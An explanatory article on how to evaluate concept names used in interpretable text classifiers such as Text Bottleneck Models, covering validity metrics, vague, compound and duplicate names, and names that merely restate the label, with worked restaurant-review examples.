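# How to measure whether concept names for text are meaningful, specific and valid

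## What a concept name is and what it means for one to be good

A concept name is a short phrase in ordinary language for a property a text may have, such as "slow service" in a restaurant review or "cites a source" in a news article. Analysts use concept names to summarise large collections of documents. Builders of interpretable models use them to make predictions that people can follow. The model first detects which concepts are present in a text, then computes its answer from only those results, so a person can see why it predicted three stars for a review. In both uses, people read the names but rarely the computation behind them, so an obscure or wrong name makes the explanation unclear or misleading even when the computation is correct.

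*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) set out the predictive design for images and reached about the same accuracy as ordinary networks on knee X-rays and bird photographs. Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, carried it over to text. In their Text Bottleneck Models a large language model gives text *t* a score *s* on each concept *c*, usually +1, 0 or −1, and a linear layer adds the scores up:

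ŷ = b + w₁·s(t, c₁) + w₂·s(t, c₂) + … 

Here ŷ is the predicted task label (the model's answer, such as a star rating), b is a baseline, and each weight w is how much a concept counts toward the prediction. Suppose the concepts are "food quality" and "atmosphere", with a baseline of 3 stars and weights of 0.6 and 0.4. A review that praises both gets 3 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 4 stars.

### Where names come from

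In the original design, people wrote the names. Experts chose the concepts for each new task, and annotators marked them on every training example, which is slow and expensive.

A language model can propose concepts instead. Ludan and colleagues' procedure starts from texts that the existing concepts don't distinguish. In one of their examples, two reviews both praise the food and atmosphere, but one gives three stars because the menu was limited and the other gives five. The model above predicts 4 for both. GPT-4 receives such cases and the existing concepts, then proposes a new concept, such as "menu variety" for these reviews. With refitted weights of, say, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the model now predicts 3.0 and 4.8. A second prompt repairs badly formed or ambiguous proposals, and the procedure keeps the concept if it improves predictions on a sample of training texts by more than a set threshold.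 The loop runs thirty times. Apart from the repair prompt, no step checks whether people understand the name.

The remaining approach is to find the concepts first and name them afterwards. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, train a model with unnamed internal dimensions, collect the phrases and example texts that activate each dimension most strongly, and have language models propose and judge a label. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, survey the same practice for single neurons and for the features found by sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's activity into many rarely active parts. Others name clusters of text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) does this with a language model, and warns that a fluent name may be attached to a statistical regularity that no person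 would recognise as a concept.

If a person writes a concept name such as "slow service" before looking for texts, one has to check whether the system finds the right ones, but for a name written for existing texts, one has to check whether it describes them.

### The concept record

A name of two or three words is rarely enough to determine which texts fit the concept. Ludan and colleagues therefore store each name in a concept record with a description, the question to ask of each text, and the rules for answering it. Their example for product reviews is below, with the longer entries condensed.

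| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | Build Quality |
| Description | How well made and durable a product is, including materials, design, manufacture and attention to detail |
| Question | What does the review say about the build quality of the product? |
| Possible answers | Positive, negative, uncertain, not applicable |
| Answer guide | Positive: sturdy, well made, good materials. Negative: flimsy, cheap, badly designed, easily broken. Uncertain: vague remarks, or praise and blame together. Not applicable: no mention of the matter |
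| Scores | Positive +1, negative −1, uncertain 0, not applicable 0 |

In the last row, a review that praises the hinge and criticizes the lid scores 0, the same as a review that never mentions construction. A concept fires on a text when the system marks it as present, which for signed scores most naturally means any score other than zero. By that reading, "Build Quality" does not fire on the hinge-and-lid review, even though the review is almost entirely about build quality. Anyone checking the name against texts has to decide beforehand whether to count that as an error.

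### Three qualities that can fail separately

Social scientists faced this problem long before concept naming was automated. Gerring (1999), in *What Makes a Concept Good?*, describes a concept as a triangle of a term, a definition and the instances it covers, and calls a concept good when the three match. Here, the concept record supplies the term and definition, and the instances are the texts on which the concept fires. Gerring lists eight criteria, including familiarity, coherence and differentiation from neighbouring concepts, and argues that meeting one can make it harder to meet another. For names attached to texts, three qualities matter most.

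A concept name is meaningful to the extent that people understand it and recognise one idea in it. It is specific to the extent that it picks out one definite property rather than several or nearly everything. It is valid to the extent that the texts the concept fires on are the texts that have the property the name describes.

A name can be clear and still be applied to the wrong texts. Ranjbar and colleagues report that their pipeline named one dimension of a news classifier "Politics", although the strongest evidence for that dimension consisted of the sports terms "points", "knee", "Manning", "Champions League" and "Manchester United". The name "Oil" fit another dimension somewhat better, since some of its phrases did concern oil and prices, but its examples also included welfare protests, power shortages and an airport collapse.

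As Feldhus and Kopf observe, a description can also fail in the opposite way, by being accurate but incomprehensible. For example, a concept named "postprandial dyspepsia" might fire on exactly those restaurant reviews whose writers had indigestion after the meal. The name would be perfectly valid and specific, but most diners would have to look it up. A gastroenterologist would not, so researchers should always report who rated a name's meaningfulness.

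A name can also be clear and true but useless, if the property it describes is as common outside the category as inside it. "Describes a visit to a restaurant" holds for practically every restaurant review, so it doesn't distinguish one group of reviews from another. Similarly, Gerring notes that a definition of "car" will not mention grease, because trucks and bicycles are greasy too.

Ranjbar and colleagues drew similar distinctions when they audited their own names. They gave an automated auditor 100 names from each of three tasks, with the phrases and examples behind them, and it scored each name from 1 to 5 for groundedness, coherence and specificity. A name passed if it scored at least 4 for groundedness, 4 for coherence and 3 for specificity, and 65% passed by majority over three runs. This gives a useful rough failure rate for names attached afterwards, but because the auditor was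 a program, it provides little evidence of what people understand. The auditor was also given mainly the texts that activated each dimension most strongly, which a name is most likely to fit.

### A vocabulary for restaurant reviews

An invented example makes the differences easier to keep in view. The task label is a rating from one to five stars, and the concept vocabulary, meaning the full set of names the model uses, has five entries:

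- "Wait over 30 minutes" is close to ideal. It names one thing, and most people would agree on it if the reviewer gives a time. The record still has to settle whether waiting for a table counts as well as waiting for food, and what to do with "we waited forever".
- "Friendly staff and fast service" is easy to understand and covers two properties. Charming waiters who take an hour leave the annotator without a right answer.
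- "Interesting aspects" is vague. Almost any review has some, and two readers need not have the same ones in mind.
- "Overall satisfaction" is a phrase everybody understands, and it may fire on just the right reviews. Its fault is that it is a label restatement: it says the star rating again in other words, so it explains nothing about the rating.
- "Menu variety" is sound, provided that the record fills a gap. The phrase names a topic and leaves open whether the concept fires on long menus, short ones or any remark about choice.

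Gerring, following the political scientist Giovanni Sartori, distinguishes vagueness from ambiguity. A term is ambiguous if its meaning is unclear, and vague if it is unclear which things it covers. "Hot food" is ambiguous because it can mean spicy food or food served at a high temperature, and either reading would make a decent concept. "Interesting aspects" is vague, and no other reading would make it a decent concept.

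### Putting numbers on validity

Measuring validity requires reference labels, which are human decisions about whether the concept is present in each text. For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 reviews report a wait of over 30 minutes, and the system flags 60 reviews, 40 of them correctly. Precision, the share of flagged reviews that are correct, is 40/60, or 0.67. Recall, the share of true cases that the system flags, is 40/50, or 0.80. Many papers combine the two into their harmonic mean, called F1, which is 0.73 here.

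Plain accuracy is misleading here because the system classifies 970 of 1,000 reviews correctly, but a concept that never fired would still get 950 right. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging recall and the share of negative texts on which the concept does not fire, which gives (40/50 + 930/950)/2 = 0.89. A concept that never fires or always fires scores 0.50.

| Case, over 1,000 reviews | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
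|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait over 30 minutes": 60 firings, 40 correct | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| The same concept, looser system: 140 firings, 45 correct | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The same concept, never fires | undefined | 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| "Interesting aspects": true of 900 reviews, fires on all | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The looser system has slightly better balanced accuracy than the system in the first row, although two thirds of its firings are wrong. This is because its 95 false alarms are only 10% of the 950 negatives. For rare concepts, precision therefore needs to be reported alongside balanced accuracy. "Interesting aspects" has very high precision and recall because the phrase is true of nearly everything, so a name can score well on both measures and still tell the reader nothing.

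Real concept names can have both low precision and low recall. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), fluent descriptions that GPT-4 had written for 300 neurons of an older language model averaged a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50, even though they had scored among the best on the automatic test then in use. The models that write descriptions have improved greatly since then, but a third of the names in Ranjbar and colleagues' 2026 audit still failed to meet the strict standard.

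Some systems rate how strongly each text shows a concept instead of answering yes or no. Rank correlation then compares the system's ordering of the texts with people's. If people rank five reviews 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by how much they complain of waiting, and the system ranks the same reviews 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, the ranks differ by 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. For n texts without ties and rank differences d, Spearman's formula gives 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. Rank correlation works well for graded properties but poorly for rare yes-or-no ones. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested how well various measures separate right descriptions from wrong ones in GPT-2 models. In the smaller model, balanced accuracy scored 0.98 out of 1, while Spearman's correlation scored 0.01. Spearman's score is probably low because most texts lack the concept, so their order relative to each other is noise.

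All of these numbers are calculated as if the reference labels were correct. If two people would label the same reviews differently, those labels are an unreliable standard, so studies also report chance-corrected agreement, which measures how much annotators agree beyond what their answer rates alone would produce.

### Use and usefulness are separate matters

A good name does not show that the model relies on the concept. Testing that requires an intervention. When Ranjbar and colleagues removed the ten dimensions that most supported a predicted emotion, its probability fell by 0.28 on average, against 0.001 when they removed ten at random. This shows that the model uses those dimensions, regardless of their names. The largest effect in the comparison came from a variant trained without any of the terms meant to make dimensions distinct and coherent. *AnyBottle* (2026) also warns that a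 predictor may rely on a well-named concept because of a spurious correlation.

A model can also predict accurately when its concepts match their names poorly. The clearest evidence comes from image models, where expert labels for concepts are easier to find. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the recorded gender of celebrities from concepts such as hair colour and glasses. A model that learned its concepts from a vision-language model's annotations predicted gender better than one trained on expert annotations (F1 of 0.99 against 0.95), but its concepts matched the experts' labels much less closely (area under the ROC curve of 0.41 against 0.75).

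*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaced learned concepts with random, meaningless projections of the network's activity, and accuracy barely fell. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) swapped the concept names for random words before annotation, and in some examples one or two of these nonsense concepts were enough for a correct prediction. The annotation procedure had tied each concept to particular classes, so a concept could reveal the class whatever its name meant. A concept called "overall satisfaction" would likewise reveal a star rating, even though its name sounds reasonable.

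### How often anyone asks people

If accuracy cannot show that a name is good, the obvious alternative is human judgment. In their survey, Feldhus and Kopf find that researchers most often show people the texts that activate a component most strongly and ask whether the description is a correct and plausible summary. Annotators have also written reference descriptions and judged whether a component's effect on a model's output agrees with its description. The survey's overview of evaluation methods lists seven studies with human judgments, only one of which, from 2024, rated readability. Ten studies in the overview used the same automatic method, in which a language model predicts activations from the description.

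Feldhus and Kopf blame this neglect on the cost and difficulty of labelling components that respond to several unrelated things, and on a research culture that writes explanations for experts who debug models. The neglect extends to explainable AI more broadly. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and could confirm a human study in only 128 of them, or 0.7%. That is surely an undercount, since their search caught only papers that mention such a study in the title or abstract. An earlier review they cite, of 300 papers from leading conferences, found that one in five had evaluated with actual users. The quality of the studies is also a worry, since 13 of the 128 did not report how many people took part, and many just asked participants to say yes or no to whether they found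 the method explainable.

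## Finding vague, compound and duplicate names

One person with the concept vocabulary and a few dozen texts can find many bad names in an afternoon, before anyone recruits raters. A vague name leaves readers unsure which texts it covers. A compound name combines properties that can occur separately, and a duplicate repeats another name in the vocabulary.

### Vague names

A quick way to identify a vague name is to try to describe a text that lacks the property. A review that says the food came in ten minutes clearly lacks "wait over 30 minutes". It is nearly impossible to describe a text that lacks "interesting aspects", because some reader will find even a complaint about parking interesting. "Menu variety" falls in between. A review may lack it by describing a short menu or by never mentioning the menu, and the concept record has to distinguish these two cases.

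Ludan and colleagues give GPT-4 an example of this fault in the prompt for repairing new concepts. The concept "product availability" has only the answers "available" and "unavailable", and neither fits a review that doesn't mention stock. The corrected record adds "uncertain" and "not applicable". But extra answers can overlap. In their sample record for "good build quality", "uncertain" and "not applicable" are both listed as the answer for a review that doesn't mention build quality. Both score 0, so the choice doesn't affect the prediction, but two careful annotators could disagree on every such review.

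It also helps to read 30 randomly drawn texts and count how many have the property. If all 30 have it, we can be 95% confident that at most about 10% of the whole collection lacks it (3/n for a random sample of n texts). A name that applies this widely separates very few texts from the rest. The sample has to come from the collection where the name will be used, because "mentions food" fits nearly every restaurant review but only some hotel reviews. Feldhus and Kopf note that language models often produce descriptions that are too broad, so this check is especially important for model-written names.

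Some names are unclear because annotators have to rely on their own opinions to apply them. The answer to "Is the product expensive?" depends on what the annotator considers a high price. Ludan and colleagues' prompt changes the question to "How does the reviewer describe the cost of the product?", mainly because the original wording encourages a yes answer. The new wording also replaces the annotator's opinion with the reviewer's, which the annotator can look for in the text.

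Other names require facts that the text doesn't contain. To tell fake news from real news, Ludan and colleagues' system accepted concepts such as "misleading information" and "unverified sources", which nobody can judge reliably from the article alone. For another concept, "Fact Checking", GPT-4 claimed that articles could be fact-checked although it had no access to outside sources. When students answered the same concept questions, their scores had a median correlation with GPT-4's of 0.32 for fake news, compared with 0.81 for restaurant reviews. Ludan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to such hard-to-measure concepts. A better concept would describe something readers can check in the text, such as "names the source of its main claim".

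A name that passes these checks may still mean different things to different people, and persistent disagreement between annotators is often the first sign.

### Compound names

Survey researchers call a question double-barrelled if it asks about two things but allows only one answer. UT Austin gives the example of asking people how much they like ice cream and hot dogs on a scale of 1 to 10. Someone who loves hot dogs and hates ice cream can't give one accurate rating. Yes-or-no questions have the same problem, because a company asked whether it provides health insurance and a pension plan may provide only one.

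Menold (2020), in *Double Barreled Questions*, ran two randomized experiments comparing double-barrelled questions with versions that kept only one of the two parts. Average answers differed between the versions, and at least one of the single-part versions had higher validity than the double-barrelled one. The versions also failed a test of measurement invariance, which checks whether different questions measure the same thing on the same scale. Menold concludes that respondents may answer one part and disregard the other. Respondents answered the double-barrelled questions as quickly as the single-part ones, and sometimes faster, so a designer can't rely on slow answers to detect the problem.

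Annotators who apply a compound name to texts face the same choice. Suppose someone labels "friendly staff" and "fast service" separately in 100 reviews. Twenty reviews get both labels, 25 get only "friendly staff", 15 get only "fast service", and 40 get neither. The compound name "friendly staff and fast service" clearly applies to the 20 reviews with both labels and clearly doesn't apply to the 40 with neither. For the 40 reviews with only one label, two thirds of the 60 with at least one, the answer depends on whether the annotator thinks the name requires both parts or only one.

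| Reading of "friendly staff and fast service" | Reviews marked as present |
|---|---|
| Both parts are necessary | 20 |
| Either part is enough | 60 |
| Only friendliness counts | 45 |
| Only speed counts | 35 |

These readings also distort any later measure of validity. If the reference labels require both parts and the system responds only to friendliness, 25 of its 45 firings count as errors, so its precision is 0.44 even if it recognises friendly staff perfectly.

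The record could state that both parts of the name are required. Every review would then have an answer, but the model would treat a restaurant with charming, slow waiters the same as one with rude, slow waiters. Splitting the name into two would let the model distinguish between these restaurants.

The obvious signs of a compound name are "and", "or", commas and slashes. Some conjunctions are harmless, as in "fish and chips", which is one dish. Doubtful cases can be settled by dividing the number of texts with only one part by the number with at least one part, which gives 40/60, or 0.67, for the staff and service example. If the result is close to 0, the parts nearly always occur together and the compound name causes few problems in that collection.

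Many compound names contain no conjunction. "Professional service" may mean that the waiters were polite, competent or punctual. Sometimes the conjunction is in the description instead. The record for "Build Quality" covers both design and materials, but a product can be cleverly designed and made of cheap plastic. An evaluator can find compounds by listing everything in the record that would justify a "yes", then asking what the annotator should answer if only one item is true. A long list alone is no reason to split a concept, since general concepts always cover several particulars. The concept is a problem when its record doesn't say how to answer if only some of the items are true.

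A phrase that restricts a property is a different case. "Exaggerated claims in news title" contains a property and a place, but an article that exaggerates only in its body clearly doesn't match the name.

### What expert reviewers found

Ludan and colleagues reviewed the names that their own system had generated. Three of the paper's authors rated every concept for six datasets on five aspects, and they settled disagreements by majority vote.

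| Aspect | What counted as a fault | Average share of concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Repeats a concept that the system already has | 25% |
| Leakage | Gives away the task label | 15% |
| Difficulty | Is harder to judge than the task label itself | 9% |
| Objectivity | Is a matter of subjective judgment | 6% |
| Relevance | Has nothing to do with the task | 1% |

One concept can have several faults, so the share of concepts with at least one fault is between 25% and 56%. The rates varied widely between datasets. Concepts for the sentiment of poems did badly on almost everything except relevance, while the faults in the hate speech concepts were mostly redundancy. The system makes 30 attempts per dataset, so each dataset has at most 30 concepts, and changing one verdict moves a dataset's rate by at least three percentage points.

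The 6% for objectivity probably underestimates how many names would puzzle a newcomer. The annotators had designed the system, so they knew what its concepts were for and had an interest in finding them good. They also answered a narrower question, whether the concept can be measured objectively. None of the five aspects covers compound names.

Majority voting also hides disagreement. Suppose three annotators check 20 names. All three accept 14 of them, and each of the other six gets one objection. No name is faulty by majority vote, even though the annotators disagreed about 30% of them. Publishing the individual votes would show which names to check again.

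Later reviews have brought in outsiders but asked them a different question. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025) built a classifier for hate speech and counter speech (replies that oppose hate speech), using only single adjectives as concepts. They sent questionnaires to 21 colleagues outside the project, and 15 responded. Each respondent saw eight replies to hateful comments, along with the predicted class and the five adjectives that mattered most to the prediction.

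Of the 600 judgments, 252 were "relevant", 180 "maybe relevant" and 168 "irrelevant". The share of "relevant" was 62% for replies that cited facts and 25% for replies that asked a question. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues add the "maybe" answers to the "relevant" ones, reach 72%, and call the explanations generally meaningful. That seems generous, since a rater might choose "maybe" because an adjective is vague. The 28% judged irrelevant also can't be compared with Ludan and colleagues' 1%, because an adjective such as "sarcastic" can be relevant to finding counter speech but wrong for a particular reply.

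### Duplicate names

Redundancy was the most common fault found in Ludan and colleagues' review, even though their prompt is meant to prevent it by listing the accepted and rejected concepts with an instruction to propose something different. In their printed example, the accepted concepts for fake news include "Misleading Information" and "Misleading Language", and the rejected ones include "Misleading Headlines". The next proposal is "Misleading Information in the Title", which has almost the same description as "Misleading Headlines".

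Requiring a new concept to improve predictions doesn't reliably exclude duplicates either. The system tests each candidate on 100 training texts, so one text can change the accuracy by one percentage point. Two noisy versions of the same concept may also predict better than one, just as the average of two imprecise thermometers is usually closer to the true temperature than a single reading. But duplicates make the explanation worse. If "food quality" has a weight of 0.6 and a duplicate enters the model, each may end up with 0.3, and a reader will think that food matters half as much as it does.

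A vocabulary of 30 names has 435 pairs, which is tedious to check by hand. The usual shortcut is an embedding model, which turns each phrase into a list of numbers, or vector, so that phrases with related meanings get similar vectors. The similarity of two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ²)

The cosine similarity of the toy vectors (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2) is 8/(3 × 3) = 0.89. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries. A reviewer sorts the pairs of names by similarity and reads down from the most similar until there are no more duplicates. Any fixed cut-off needs testing on pairs that a person has judged, because the typical similarity differs between embedding models.

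Names can have similar vectors without being duplicates. "Fast service" and "slow service" often do, because they are about the same subject. Whether they are redundant depends on how concepts are scored. One concept for speed covers both if scores are +1 and −1, but two yes-or-no concepts can both be absent from a review that never mentions speed. Descriptions can also look similar because they share stock phrases. Several of the fake news records contain the words "factual errors, inaccurate comparisons, or claims that are not supported by evidence", so comparing whole descriptions would make them look even more alike than their names do.

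Embeddings can also miss names that are worded differently but pick out the same texts, such as "slow kitchen" and "starving by the time we ate". Comparing the texts each name fires on can find these duplicates. Suppose "slow kitchen" fires on 22 reviews and the other name on 20, with 18 in common. Together they cover 24 reviews, so their overlap is 18/24, or 0.75. "Friendly staff" and "fast service" overlap on only 20 of 60, or 0.33. This measure can miss a narrow name contained in a broad one. If "long wait for dessert" fires on four reviews and "slow kitchen" fires on all of them, the overlap is only 4/22, or 0.18. Dividing the number of shared reviews by the smaller of the two totals instead gives 4/4, or 1, which shows that the broader name fully covers the narrower one.

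Two names that fire on largely the same texts may still describe different properties, as "sea view" and "fresh fish" might in reviews from a harbour town. A person therefore reviews each pair that scores high on either measure and decides whether a text could have one property without the other.

### Automatic checks on clarity and form

A language model can also grade the names directly. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LITE*, used GPT-4o to evaluate taxonomies, which are trees of general and more specific terms. Their rubric for the clarity of a single name has three levels:

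- 0 for a name whose meaning is undefined, contradictory or highly ambiguous. The example is "Certain".
- 5 for a name that is generally clear but may confuse people in some cases, or is slightly wordy. The example is "A Certain Disease".
- 10 for a precise, unambiguous and concise name, such as "Disease".

Three computer science graduate students scored each name separately, discussed any scores that differed by more than two points out of ten, and averaged the results. GPT-4o's clarity scores correlated with theirs at 0.76 to 0.77 on three taxonomies. Without the rubric or examples, its correlations were 0.58, 0.79 and 0.82, so the full instructions improved agreement on only one of the three taxonomies.

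The instructions helped far more with overlapping names. A second rubric scores a group of terms 0 if they are nearly identical, 5 if they overlap somewhat, such as "apple", "orange" and "citrus fruits", and 10 if they are all distinct. With this rubric, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.81 to 0.88 with the students' scores, compared with −0.12 to 0.43 without instructions. Most of the gain came from the examples, so anyone who adapts such a rubric to concept names should include examples from their own vocabulary.

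The clarity rubric's scores can be misleading. The misspelled "prothesis" got a 0, the same as the meaningless "Certain", although most readers would understand the misspelling and anyone could fix it. The rubric grades names without reference to the texts, so it gives "Disease" full marks even though that name would apply to almost every record in a medical collection. Scores also depend on the model used for grading, and a small one, Qwen2-7b, tended to give higher scores to the vague names that a screen is supposed to catch.

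Simple word lists are worse at finding vague names. Zhang and colleagues calculated the share of words in each name that were not on a list of vague terms. A taxonomy of artificial intelligence terms scored 0.981 out of 1, so the list found almost no vague words. Manual checkers rated the clarity of the same names 7.93 out of 10. One reason for the difference may be that 12.7% of the names in the parent taxonomy contained undefined abbreviations, which a list of vague words would not include.

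Rules about length or form take just as little effort to apply. A rule can ban conjunctions, limit names to five words or allow only single adjectives, as Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues did. Adjectives are short and familiar, and they can't contain an "and". Their vocabulary also drew on expert knowledge, since it came from the research literature and from social scientists. Even so, several problems remained.

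For 100 offensive German posts, the ten adjectives with the highest scores included the German words for "pejorative", "derogatory", "degrading", "devaluing" and "slanderous", and two words that both translate as "defamatory". The model's test results levelled off at around 100 adjectives, which Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues take as a possible sign of redundancy. When they shuffled the scores of one adjective at a time among the texts, the results barely changed for any adjective except "insulting", as one would expect if most adjectives gave the same information as others.

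A single word can also be far too general. The model listed "exclusionary" among the ten most relevant adjectives for a comment about enjoying a film, a crude insult and a remark about a Chicago train line. It can also be unclear what an adjective describes. The model listed "sexist" for the insult, but the word described the earlier comment that the insult was a reply to.

When Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues added a definition of each adjective to the prompt, the new scores correlated with the old ones at only 0.63 on one dataset and 0.59 on another. Telling the model to answer as a linguist, a psychologist or a content moderator changed the scores much less, with correlations of about 0.9 on average. GPT-4o wrote the definitions, and some may have been poor, but the drop suggests that the adjectives alone left much of their meaning unspecified. Any vocabulary can be tested in a similar way,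 by scoring the same texts with the name alone and with the full record, then examining the names whose scores change most. Classification results can't replace this test, because a builder who looked only at F1 would have left the definitions out. Adding them lowered F1 slightly, from 0.781 to 0.778 on one dataset and from 0.739 to 0.702 on the other.

### Features with several meanings

Some names are compound because they describe a group of texts that covers more than one topic. One of Zhang and colleagues' taxonomies, produced by automatic clustering, contained the entry "Corporate Financial Reports and Feng Shui Culture". Shortening it to "Corporate Financial Reports" would make the name clearer but less accurate, since the cluster would still contain the texts about feng shui.

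A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated kinds of text, because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each neuron or feature five descriptions. Its method collects 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of the feature's activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and has a language model describe each cluster. One GPT-2 XL neuron, which an earlier project had labelled as possibly having a single meaning, received descriptions about quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and the articles "a" and "an" before certain nouns.

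Kopf and colleagues test a description by comparing how strongly the feature responds to texts written to fit it and to ordinary control texts. The score is the probability that a fitting text gets the stronger response, so 0.5 is chance. For GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of the five descriptions averaged 0.85, while a method that writes only one description scored 0.64. That comparison is biased toward the new method, because the best of five attempts will beat a single attempt even if all of them are guesses. When Kopf and colleagues assigned descriptions from other neurons at random, the best of five still scored 0.65. The improvement from 0.65 to 0.85 is a fairer measure of what the method adds, and it is still large. For features from sparse autoencoders, the best description scored only 0.57 and 0.54 in the two models tested, so writing more descriptions helped little there.

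The method produces five descriptions for every feature, even one with a single meaning. Kopf and colleagues therefore calculate the average cosine similarity between the five. A low average suggests that the feature has several meanings, and a high average suggests that the descriptions are duplicates. Nearly every description of one feature mentioned units of time, and those can be merged into a single name. They report that the similarity scores correlated highly with human judgment, but only one person, a co-author of the paper, provided the ratings, and only for six features.

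An accurate label for a feature with several unrelated meanings lists them, ideally with the share of firings that each one explains. If the list is too long to be useful, rewording it won't help, because the feature will still have several meanings. The analyst can instead leave the feature out of the explanation or train the model differently.

### Repair and retest

An annotator can often narrow a vague name by going back to the reviews marked with it and noting what prompted each mark. If most of the reviews marked "interesting aspects" describe unfamiliar food, "describes an unusual dish" may be the concept that people had in mind. If the reasons have nothing in common, the annotator should drop the name.

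Concepts can become too narrow. When Ludan and colleagues trained their system on only 50 restaurant reviews, performance on new reviews improved until the model had about five concepts, then declined. They attribute part of the decline to overly specific concepts such as "Menu Misrepresentation", which never appeared in five runs with 250 training reviews.

A compound name should be split so that each part has its own record. Each part then needs a duplicate check, because splitting can create new duplicates. For example, splitting "friendly staff and fast service" produces "fast service", which overlaps with "wait over 30 minutes" if that concept is already in the vocabulary. If the analysis doesn't need the exact threshold, the two can be merged into "speed of service", with separate answers for fast, slow, mixed and unmentioned. The merged record should cover both old concepts, because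 deleting one of them instead may lose texts that only it matched.

A language model can draft the new record, but a person needs to check it against real texts. Ludan and colleagues prompt a model to look for overlapping or missing answers, leading questions and answer guides with too little detail. The prompt contains no texts from the dataset, so this check can't detect a property that holds for nearly all of them. In one repair, the model tidied the answers for a concept called "review sentiment" but kept the name, which would be a label restatement in a model that predicts the sentiment of reviews.

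Changing a record can change the answers even if the name stays the same, as the experiment with adjective definitions showed, so old labels can't be reused. The new labels should come from texts that weren't used in the repair. Ludan and colleagues' system tests a new concept on the same training set that prompted it, so a concept tailored to a few odd reviews may get credit for handling those same reviews.

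An analyst with 200 reviews could use 100 to find and repair the faults and set aside the other 100 for testing. The analyst would then count, as before, how many of the second 100 have the property, how many contain only one part of it, and how many leave the annotator without a clear answer. If those results lead to another change of wording, the next test needs new reviews, because the second 100 have now been used for repair too.

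## Finding names that only restate the answer

In a model that predicts star ratings, the concept "overall satisfaction" restates the label, because the stars are the reviewer's record of overall satisfaction. It does so even though the name is neither vague nor compound and may have no duplicate in the vocabulary. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) gives the equivalent for images, the explanation that a picture shows a cat because it is a cat.

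A model that uses such a name looks interpretable because the visible part of its calculation is simple, but the hard part is hidden. In a Text Bottleneck Model, a language model reads a restaurant review and decides how satisfied the customer was, which amounts to predicting the rating. The linear layer then copies that answer, so its weights show only that satisfied customers give more stars.

Builders who select concepts by accuracy will tend to keep names that only restate the answer. Ludan and colleagues ran their system five times on the same restaurant reviews, and the final models had mean squared errors of 0.29, 0.36, 0.43, 0.48 and 0.48. The two best models both contained concepts that reveal the label, such as "Dining Experience" and "Overall Restaurant Quality". The study's reviewers found this fault in 15% of concepts on average.

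### Comparing the name with the label

The easiest test is to search each concept name for the label's own words. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) discards any candidate concept that contains a class name. This catches "a car" if the class is "car", but misses it if the class is "automobile". Unless the search matches only whole words, it also discards "delicate whiskers" for the class "cat", because "delicate" contains "cat". The search is almost useless for star ratings, since a name like "overall satisfaction" restates the rating without containing a number or the word "star".

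Embedding similarity can catch synonyms. Oikarinen and colleagues use it in a pipeline for image classifiers. GPT-3 first lists each class's important features, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. Five filters then shorten the list. The last column below shows how many names each filter removed for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Filter | Rule for removing a concept | Removed |
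|---|---|---|
| Length | The name is longer than 30 characters | 3 |
| Similarity to the label | Cosine similarity to any class name is above 0.85 | 10 |
| Duplicates | Cosine similarity to a concept already in the set is above 0.9 | 10 |
| Presence in the data | The average of its five highest scores on training images is below a cut-off, between 0.25 and 0.28 depending on the dataset | 7 |
| Faithful learning | After training, the similarity between the model's unit and the concept it should represent is below 0.45 | 5 |

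Only the second filter checks for restatements. It combines similarities from a sentence encoder and from the text half of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Seven of the ten names it removed restate a class: "a cat", "a deer", "a horse", "a plane", "a car", "car" and "cars". The other three are not restatements, because "vehicle" also fits the ships, trucks and airplanes in the collection, "animal" fits six of the ten classes even though it was too close to "dog", and a "truck driver" is something one might see near a truck.

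The cut-off of 0.85 came mainly from trial and error. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses 0.9 with an encoder for medical images, and neither number necessarily suits restaurant reviews. Labels for text often need rewording, because an embedding of a label such as "5" carries little meaning. An analyst can instead compare each name with several phrases, such as "positive review" and "the customer liked the restaurant", and check the names in order, starting with the most similar. The list will still include some names that are on the same subject but don't restate the answer, and it may miss a restatement in unusual words, such as "left with a smile".

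Overall accuracy doesn't show whether the filter is necessary. When Oikarinen and colleagues switched it off, accuracy rose from 86.26% to 86.74% on CIFAR-10 and from 71.89% to 71.93% on ImageNet. But in a CIFAR-10 model without any of the five filters, the three largest weights for the class "automobile" were on the concepts "cars", "car" and "a car". With all the filters, the largest were on four wheels and a steering wheel.

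### Asking whether the concept performs the task

A person can recognise "left with a smile" as a restatement without a similarity score. Ludan and colleagues asked annotators whether each concept performs the labelling task directly, and whether each concept question was easier than the task, about as hard, or harder. They counted only "harder" as a fault, but "about as hard" is a useful warning sign. For example, deciding whether a customer was satisfied overall takes the same reading and judgement as guessing the star rating.

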